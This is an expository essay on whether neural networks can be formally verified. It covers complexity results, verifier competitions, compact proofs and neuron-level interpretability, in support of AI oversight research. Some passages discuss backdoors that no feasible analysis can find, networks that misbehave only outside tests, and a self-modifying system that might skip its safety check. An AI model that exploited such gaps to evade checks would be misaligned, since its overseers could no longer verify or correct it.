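Trying every possible input is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens. A computer testing a billion billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

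A chatbot generates text in many passes, each adding one token. Suppose it always picks the most probable token and its input is limited to the last 1,000 tokens. After at most 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps, it must either have stopped or received the same input twice, in which case it will repeat itself forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for this chatbot.

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any program, given enough time and memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are not Turing-complete if their numbers have finite precision. Other papers prove that transformers are Turing-complete, but they let a quantity grow that is fixed in a real model. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a construction in which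 the precision grows in proportion to the running time of the simulated program. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), the network multiplies its attention scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. These scores determine how much each position in the text draws on the others.

When a model can write files and run code, each pass still stops, but the model and its tools together can run any program, if we ignore the memory limits of real machines. A user might ask it to run program `a` on input `i` and then send an email. If it follows such requests faithfully, predicting whether it will ever send the email means solving the halting problem. The difficulty comes from the request rather than the weights. A developer who doesn't want the system to send emails can withhold the email tool.

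### Networks built from logic formulas

Decidable questions can still take too long to answer. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube.

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check fast. "Can this network produce a forbidden output?" is in NP because an input that produces such an output is evidence. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. The logic problem 3-SAT is NP-complete. Most researchers believe that no NP-complete problem has a fast method, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

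Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks that use ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. We can see why by turning a 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", the network computes

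ReLU(c − a − b)

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. To rule out values in between, the network also computes the following for each variable x:

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This term is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive between them. The network's output is the sum of all these terms, so it can reach 0 exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. A tool that could quickly determine, for every ReLU network, whether the output can reach 0 would solve 3-SAT quickly.

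The result is therefore about the class of all ReLU networks, including those built from hard formulas. It doesn't show how hard it is to check networks produced by ordinary training.

The difficulty is that each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we knew which ReLUs did which, the network would reduce to one linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, intended for use in aircraft. Their method avoids most of the combinations by considering a ReLU's two cases separately only when necessary.

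In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws much stronger conclusions from a worst-case result. Yao argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, so finding a violation is NP-complete, and warns that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. Yao grants that methods like Reluplex have shown promise on specific, bounded problems, but still concludes that no system can be both AI and safety-critical in the engineering sense. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the aircraft networks. Großmann concludes more cautiously that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

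### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not determine how slow the best method must be. Until recently, many researchers addressed this question by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The network above has about one ReLU for each variable and one for each clause, so the hypothesis implied that verifying ReLU networks takes time exponential in the number of ReLUs in the worst case.

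In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that it came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

The refutation removes the support for the exponential lower bound for ReLU networks and for many similar bounds for other problems. It also disproves a stronger version of the hypothesis, which researchers had used to argue that for some problems no method is much better than trying every possibility.

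Network verification is still NP-complete, because the proof doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP is still open. The new methods for 3-SAT may also be too slow to help. For example, if the exponent grew like the square root of the number of variables, a formula with 10,000 variables would still take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps (roughly 10³⁰), down from 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A faster method for 3-SAT also might not beat existing methods for networks, because translating a network into a formula takes many variables for each arithmetic operation, so the formula can have far more variables than the network has ReLUs.

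### Transformers that count

Some results about transformers don't depend on unproved hypotheses. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified transformer in which each position in the text draws on exactly one other position, the one with the highest score. They ask whether a given network accepts at least one text, of any length. This could be a safety question if "accepts" meant "takes a forbidden action".

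The problem is provably EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it with memory exponential in the size of the network, and no problem solvable with exponential memory is harder. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if P equals NP.

The proof relies on small networks that accept only enormous texts. One of their examples accepts only texts that count in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a letter and a separator after each number:

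0000a#0001b#0010a# … #1111b#

The network checks that each number is one larger than the number before it and that neighbouring letters form permitted pairs. The shortest text it accepts has 16 blocks of 6 symbols, or 96 symbols. With 40-digit numbers, the network is only moderately larger, but the shortest accepted text has more than a trillion blocks.

For the full proof, Bergsträßer and colleagues place many such counts one after another and check each against the one before. This gives a network whose size is bounded by a fixed power of n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10 this is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols, which no computer could store.

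A real model with a fixed window can't process such a text. If we ask only about texts that fit in a window of reasonable size, the problem is in NP again, because an accepted text is short enough to serve as evidence. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode large counters, which might be easier to verify. They also cite a proof that verification is undecidable for some transformers with unlimited numerical precision.

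### Two arguments about alignment

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, applies these results to alignment and derives a trilemma in which no checker can be sound (never approving a misaligned system), complete (approving every aligned one) and tractable (fast in the sense of complexity theory) at once. Agarwal accepts that language models with fixed windows and finite precision are not Turing-complete, and relies on NP-hardness for them.

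If P ≠ NP, the result of Katz and colleagues implies the trilemma for some properties of ReLU networks. Agarwal's claim that the trilemma holds for every non-trivial property is too strong. For example, "outputs 0 when the input is 0" is a non-trivial semantic property, and running the network once is enough to check it.

Agarwal's second argument is about testing. In a simple example, a system has one parameter θ and outputs 1 if its input x, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, but only the first is aligned. Nine tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give the same results for both, and any finite set of tests leaves a similar gap.

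This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. But a checker that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, while the proof assumes that the checker can only run it. The argument therefore doesn't apply to program analysis or to any method that examines a network's weights.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches a similar trilemma by considering larger collections of systems. One part of the argument applies Rice's theorem to all programs. Another uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to show that no procedure can certify every safe design across all finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed finite system, although checking it may take far too long in the worst case.

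The paper also proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a self-modifying AI system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. But developers could check the modified system before running it, as Facebook reruns Infer on each change. This would take a lot of computation, and it would only work if the system couldn't skip the check.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument against using one AI to supervise another doesn't apply to a supervisor that only checks proofs. The argument is that a supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be just as general, and so just as hard to verify. But the proof checker Lean could verify an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although it could never have found one. A simple supervisor could likewise check a safety proof written by a much more capable system, if such a proof exists and someone can state precisely what it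 has to prove.

### Does reading the weights help?

Reading the parameter settled the question in Agarwal's example, but that system has only one parameter. Reading a large network's weights might reveal nothing useful about its behaviour that tests couldn't.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, discuss a finite analogue of Rice's theorem for circuits, which are programs that take inputs of a fixed size and always stop, like a single pass through a network. Every semantic property of a circuit is decidable, so the analogue is about speed. Roughly, if a fast procedure can determine a semantic property by reading a circuit, then another fast procedure can determine it just by running the circuit on inputs of its choice. If this were true, a fast check of a network's weights could establish only facts about its behaviour that fast testing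 could also establish.

The analogue of Rice's theorem for circuits would follow if perfect obfuscation were possible. A perfect obfuscator would rewrite any circuit so that its text revealed nothing that one couldn't learn by running it. Obfuscation doesn't change a circuit's behaviour, so a checker for a semantic property would have to give the same answer before and after. But after obfuscation, the checker could use only information that tests also provide.

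Barak and colleagues proved that perfect obfuscation is impossible in general. Their counterexample is a program with two secret passwords and a secret bit. Given the first password, the program outputs the second. Given the text of another program, it runs that program on the first password and outputs the secret bit if the result is the second password. Someone who can only run the program has almost no chance of guessing a password and learning the bit. But someone who has the program's text, however scrambled, can give the program its own text as input. The program then runs that text on the first password, gets the second, and outputs the bit. Circuits need a more complicated counterexample because a circuit is too large to fit into its own input.

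If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as almost all cryptographers believe, the counterexample also refutes the finite analogue for a checker that only has to handle circuits from this family. It doesn't settle the analogue for all circuits, but it shows that reading a program can reveal something about its behaviour that no feasible amount of testing would.

Under a further cryptographic assumption, perfect obfuscation is also impossible for constant-depth threshold circuits, which closely resemble neural networks. Each gate in such a circuit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and the number of layers stays the same as the circuits grow. Reading a circuit can therefore reveal more than testing it, even if the circuit doesn't have many layers.

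Weaker forms of obfuscation may still hide a great deal. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This form guarantees only that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The article describes it as hiding everything except a program's inputs and outputs, but that is the perfect obfuscation that Barak and colleagues ruled out.

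Even this weaker guarantee could hide the structure that an analyst needs. If a readable network and an unreadable one had the same size and behaviour, their obfuscated versions would look alike. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks, concludes that analysing deliberately obfuscated weights would be hopeless in the worst case. Unreadable networks can exist, since cryptographers know how to plant backdoors that no feasible analysis can find.

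### Is there always an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) nevertheless expects the surprising behaviour of trained networks to have explanations. It bases this on a principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a version of this principle as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output.

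Take a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Say that it has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit's outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ of producing an output with the same ending. The probability that none does is then

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

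For n = 5, this probability is already less than one in ten trillion. Some circuits do have property P. For example, the circuit that flips every bit obviously has it, because it turns n final zeros into n final ones.

ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some kind of explanation. More precisely, it conjectures that there is a fast verifier that reads a circuit and a string of advice. For every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice would make the verifier accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice would.

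If the conjecture required the verifier to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random circuits, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The weaker version lets the verifier accept some circuits without the property, so acceptance is evidence of the property rather than proof.

Sometimes the evidence is weak. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits with no visible pattern. The final n output bits then depend only on the scrambled part, which leaves just 2ⁿ relevant inputs instead of 2²ⁿ. Each still has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing n final zeros, so the probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. Some circuits of this kind have property P for no further reason, so ARC expects the verifier to accept them based on the unchanged bits alone. It would also accept similar circuits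 that lack the property.

ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network also has a surprising property, a loss far lower than that of a network with random weights. If such surprises always have explanations, researchers could use them to estimate how often a network will misbehave, even if it never misbehaves in tests. People needn't be able to understand the explanations. ARC says that if the conjecture were false, it might lose confidence in this approach and change the direction of its research.

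Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't provide a way to find the advice. A satisfiable 3-SAT formula also has short evidence, an assignment of true and false to its variables that satisfies it, but no known method finds one quickly for every such formula. ARC hopes to avoid searching the finished network for all of its structure by recording each new structure as it appears in the weights during training. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding and using structure in this way.

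## What can be proved today about trained networks?

Network verification means proving that a network's outputs satisfy a stated condition for every input in a stated set. The leading tools work like Astrée, passing simplified descriptions of many inputs through the network at once.

### From ranges to lines

Here is a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output y:

h₁ = max(x, 0)

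h₂ = max(−x, 0)

y = h₁ + h₂

Range analysis gives both h₁ and h₂ the range [0, 1], so y gets [0, 2]. The true range of y is [0, 1], because h₁ and h₂ are never both positive. The ranges don't record this, just as in the false alarm about division by zero they didn't record that two variables were equal.

Splitting on the sign of x recovers the true range of y. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₁ is x, h₂ is 0, and y is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ is 0, h₂ is −x, and y is again between 0 and 1.

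In a larger network, each ReLU may need its own split, and each split can double the number of cases. But *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that a ReLU needs no split if its input can't change sign within the set of network inputs being checked. For example, a ReLU whose input always lies between 2 and 5 passes it on unchanged. ReLUs whose inputs can be either positive or negative are called unstable, and checking a smaller set usually leaves fewer of them.

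Better descriptions reduce the number of splits further. Instead of a range, a verifier can bound each ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, max(x, 0) never rises above (x + 1)/2, and never falls below ax for any slope a from 0 to 1. Similarly, max(−x, 0) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the upper lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, so this proof needs no split at all.

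Bounding units with lines doesn't always give the exact output range. Suppose both units compute max(x, 0) and the output is their difference, which is always 0. Ranges give [−1, 1], and the best lines give only [−½, ½]. If we split on the sign of x, the bounds in each half are exactly 0.

Branch and bound combines the two techniques. The verifier first computes linear bounds for the whole set of inputs. If these are inconclusive, it splits the set, or an unstable ReLU, into two cases and recomputes the bounds with lines that fit each case more closely. It drops a case once the bounds prove that the condition holds there, and stops if it finds an input that violates the condition. In the worst case it still goes through all the combinations.

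The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. The α stands for slopes like a above, which the tool adjusts to get the tightest bounds. The β makes splits more useful. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, splitting a ReLU may not tighten the linear bounds by itself, because these bounds treat each ReLU separately. Suppose the current case assumes that a ReLU's input z is at least 0. Then for any β ≥ 0, y − βz is at most y, so a lower bound on y − βz is also a lower bound on y. The verifier looks for the β that gives the highest bound. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cases at once.

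### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. Each task consisted of a network, a condition and a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. The tool had to prove the condition or find an input that violates it.

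α,β-CROWN won. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. Nearly a third of the tasks came from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and without these its share was 91%. The table shows some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Condition | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone is stable throughout a region of states | 80 of 80 |
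| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable over ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to a picture don't change its label | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Same | 177 of 200 |
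| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same | 18 of 18 |

In 2017, Katz and colleagues studied collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 tasks on the same networks within a limit of 116 seconds per task, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 conditions for VGG-16, the largest network, but only two proved any for the drone controller, which has 275 parameters. The time limits partly explain this, since they averaged 20 minutes for VGG-16 and less than half a minute for the controller. The conditions also differ, because the controller's cover whole regions of states, while each VGG-16 condition covers small changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel.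 Such small changes probably leave most ReLUs stable.

The sentence classifiers come closest to people's concerns about chatbots. One of them recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns the sentence into numbers, and a small network with 30 inputs then classifies it. The proof covers only the small network, and only for inputs in a box around the paraphrases that the researchers generated. A new paraphrase could fall outside the box.

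None of the competition's networks generates text. A language model with 100 billion weights would be about 700 times as large as VGG-16 and more than a million times as large as the vision transformers. On those transformers, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 77 of 200 tasks.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. The method checks whether the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. For one size of change, it certified 20 of 50 samples. However, it multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor of 2, because a factor of 1.5 allowed some false certificates. Random tests and deliberate attacks found no false certificates with the larger factor, but they don't prove that there are none.

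Verifiers can also have bugs. When a tool reports a violation, the organisers can run the network on the offending input. They have no similar check for proofs, so they discover a wrong one only if they already know the answer or another tool finds a violation. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It may simply be better at these tasks, but the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other benchmarks. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 decided tasks, had no penalties, although its makers had Anthropic's Claude write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

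### Easier than the worst case?

Trained networks are much easier to verify than one would expect from the number of ReLU combinations. α,β-CROWN often needed two seconds for a collision-avoidance network, which is too short for any tool to examine more than a tiny fraction of the combinations. SuperSimple, an entry that computes linear bounds but never splits, still produced 544 proofs.

The tasks in a competition aren't a random sample, because organisers and participants prefer those that are neither trivial nor hopeless. One benchmark's background data are more representative. They come from running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Only 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, though the share was 14% for one network. But these networks were trained with a method meant to make them easier to verify.

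The competition included 100 networks built from logic formulas, like those in the proof that verification is NP-complete. The formulas were random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, decided all 100 correctly, so these networks were easier for α,β-CROWN than the vision transformers were. Random formulas of this size are often easy, and a network built from a carefully chosen formula could be much harder. The results show that both trained networks and networks built from formulas can be far easier to verify than the worst case, but they don't show that trained networks are the easier of the two.

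The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how it computes its outputs. Relusplitter, in effect an obfuscator for networks, rewrites a network so that it behaves the same but has more unstable ReLUs. On a benchmark of 120 tasks with original and rewritten networks, SuperSimple decided only 52, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided them all. The time limit for the rewritten networks was three times the usual one. Ordinary training by gradient descent is not designed to make ReLUs unstable, or to keep them stable.

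### Shorter proofs through understanding

The verifiers described so far don't require an explanation of how a network solves its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network compute, to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" reports on 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random start to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. Doing so proves the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and requires no understanding of how the networks work, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The paper presents 102 proof strategies, written to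 see how much such understanding could shorten the proof.

The networks use a simple method. The last position in the sequence gives more attention to larger numbers, and the network copies the number that gets the most attention. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a number that is larger by 5 gets almost 500 times as much.

Because attention takes a weighted average, a proof can skip most inputs. For example, if the network outputs 20 for both 5, 5, 20, 7 and 9, 9, 20, 7, then it must also output 20 for 5, 9, 20, 7. In general, the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Checking only these and reusing some intermediate results cut the work to about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

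Even shorter proofs, with about two million operations, needed more knowledge of the network. One version guaranteed only 35%. Another used the fact that some of the network's components barely vary with one of the numbers, and guaranteed 70% with about the same number of operations. The guarantees tended to be better for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

These guarantees are about averages. A proof of at least 95.3% accuracy allows any answer on almost 800,000 sequences, so it would not rule out a network that fails on a few carefully chosen inputs.

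### Why small errors add up

No explanation fits a trained network exactly. The attention scores in these transformers come from multiplying several tables of weights, and the product is very close to a simple pattern in which only the size of the number matters. Gross and colleagues found that simplifying the product introduced only a small error, but when they simplified each table separately, they had to allow for the worst way the separate errors could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

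The same problem arises between layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a rule of this form:

new error bound ≤ K × old error bound + error added by this layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. The real errors may mostly cancel, but we can't assume this in a proof without a reason.

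Astrée's makers stopped a similar explosion in digital filters with a formula that relates successive outputs. Such a relation existed because engineers had designed the filters. Gross and colleagues suspect that the leftover errors in a network often have no such structure, and that no short explanation exists for why they stay small. They suggest that researchers may have to accept estimates for typical cases instead of proofs about the worst case.

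### Later compact proofs

Later work extended the method to networks with ReLUs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They found that one layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, with one rectangle per ReLU. This let them bound the layer's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

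Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proofs of the networks' accuracy relied on an explanation of how the networks work, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks in that half did not work as the explanation claimed. An earlier explanation by other researchers gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100. A failed proof can therefore reveal a gap in an explanation that had seemed convincing, although the proof may also just have been too crude.

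People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of recurring features. In principle, the procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the procedure gave meaningful bounds within single layers, but the errors were too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model.

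### Compared with proofs about code

The A340 proof covered 132,000 lines of code and every run allowed by the stated sensor ranges. The closest equivalent for networks is in collision avoidance, where a single proof can cover a continuous range of flight situations, but those networks have only five inputs and 13,000 parameters. For large image classifiers, each of the competition's proofs covers only pictures close to one given picture, so 18 proofs about VGG-16 leave almost all possible pictures unchecked.

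The conditions are also narrower than they may appear. Astrée could take its specification from the rules of C, but a person has to supply a picture's correct label, and the proof covers only pictures nearly identical to the labeled one. For the small transformers of Gross and colleagues, the correct answer is known for every input, so a guarantee can be stated for all inputs. Nobody has defined the correct answer to everything a user might ask a chatbot.

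## Do trained networks have parts that can be understood separately?

Ordinary code helps program analysers because its procedures have limited effects and the same forms recur from one program to the next. Programmers' reasons for writing this way don't apply to a trained network's weights, which nobody has to read or maintain, but training might still produce similar structure.

A piece of a network counts as a part here if we can describe what it does and its interactions with the rest are limited. Both conditions must hold for the description to stand in for the piece, the way a procedure summary stands in for a procedure in compositional analysis. A pattern should also recur in many places in one network and, ideally, in networks trained separately.

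The smallest candidates for parts are neurons. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. A neuron computes one number, its activation a, multiplies a fixed list of numbers w by it, and adds the result to a running total r:

r ← r + a·w

All later layers read this total. This is like a program in which every procedure communicates through the same global variables. A transformer's design therefore does little to limit interactions between neurons, and any limits have to come from training.

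### Does each neuron have one job?

Many researchers stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because each neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

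In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. Roughly 90% of these cases have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though it used a different model and weaker tools.

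Tracking neurons through training shows that many of the seemingly unrelated things a neuron responds to are connected. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and readers could disagree about whether these are one topic or three. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the number only as a rough guide.

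Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the neuron based on the texts that activate it doesn't mention "John".

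A good description should also predict what a neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using these, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a given passage, though this test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. They concede that some neurons really do have unrelated functions.

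### How many neurons at a time?

Even if every neuron has a simple description, explaining a single output may require too many of these descriptions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The increase was much smaller in some families, such as Granite, where the number rose from 121,000 to 170,000. The Goodfire test had also left one group of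 neurons, which is active for every token, untouched. Counting that group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%.

A neuron may therefore resemble a single machine instruction more than a procedure. Each instruction in a program has a short, precise description, but the program can still be hard to check, as the Goldbach program is. A compositional analysis of a network would need larger parts, each made of many neurons but still easy to describe briefly.

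### Circuits that recur

A circuit is a set of connected neurons or other components that perform a task together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They used a second network, trained to imitate the model's neuron layers. Its units, called features, are rarely active and easier to interpret than neurons. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

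The middle step can thus be replaced without rebuilding the rest, much as a caller can use a different value returned by a procedure. But Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that didn't go through Texas.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained separately. They found small sets of the model's own neurons that represent steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. Because two methods found similar circuits in two models, there is good evidence that the circuit is not an accident of one training run. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for this circuit because Lindsey and colleagues had already found it, so we can't infer from this what proportion of circuits recur.

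Arora and colleagues also measured how well a circuit accounts for a task. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has", although the nearest noun is not the subject. Let m be the strength of this preference. They computed it for the whole model, for the model with every neuron fixed at its average activation, and for the model with only the circuit's neurons free to vary:

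faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(all fixed)) / (m(whole model) − m(all fixed))

If the preference is 4.8 with only the circuit's neurons free, 1 with all neurons fixed and 5 in the whole model, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. A second test fixed the circuit's neurons and left the others free. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the preference should drop to the level with all neurons fixed. On four kinds of sentence, with 300 pairs of examples to find each circuit and 40 to test it, about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to a perfect score on both measures. The attention layers kept running throughout, so the 200 neurons don't do the task alone.

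Before these language models existed, *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay that Cammarata co-wrote, proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks and gave examples from image models. Several such models detect dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately, then combine the results. Cammarata now thinks another example in the essay was a mistake. A car feature seemed to be spread over a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but no later neuron uses that combination.

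Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so a convincing explanation can be wrong. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that, when analyzed with standard statistics, appeared to show a response to photographs of people. Changing a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by replacing its representation of Texas with one of California is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because it tests a specific prediction about the original model.

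### What circuit tracing leaves out

The second network imitates the original only in part. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a version with 10 million features for a small 18-layer transformer. When they ran it in place of the model's neuron layers, it predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.

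Researchers add correction terms to make the imitation match the original exactly on the particular text they are tracing. These terms are unexplained, and sometimes they account for nearly all the activity. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with irregular capitals and spacing. The model refused, but almost all the activity on the disguised words was in the correction terms, so they couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

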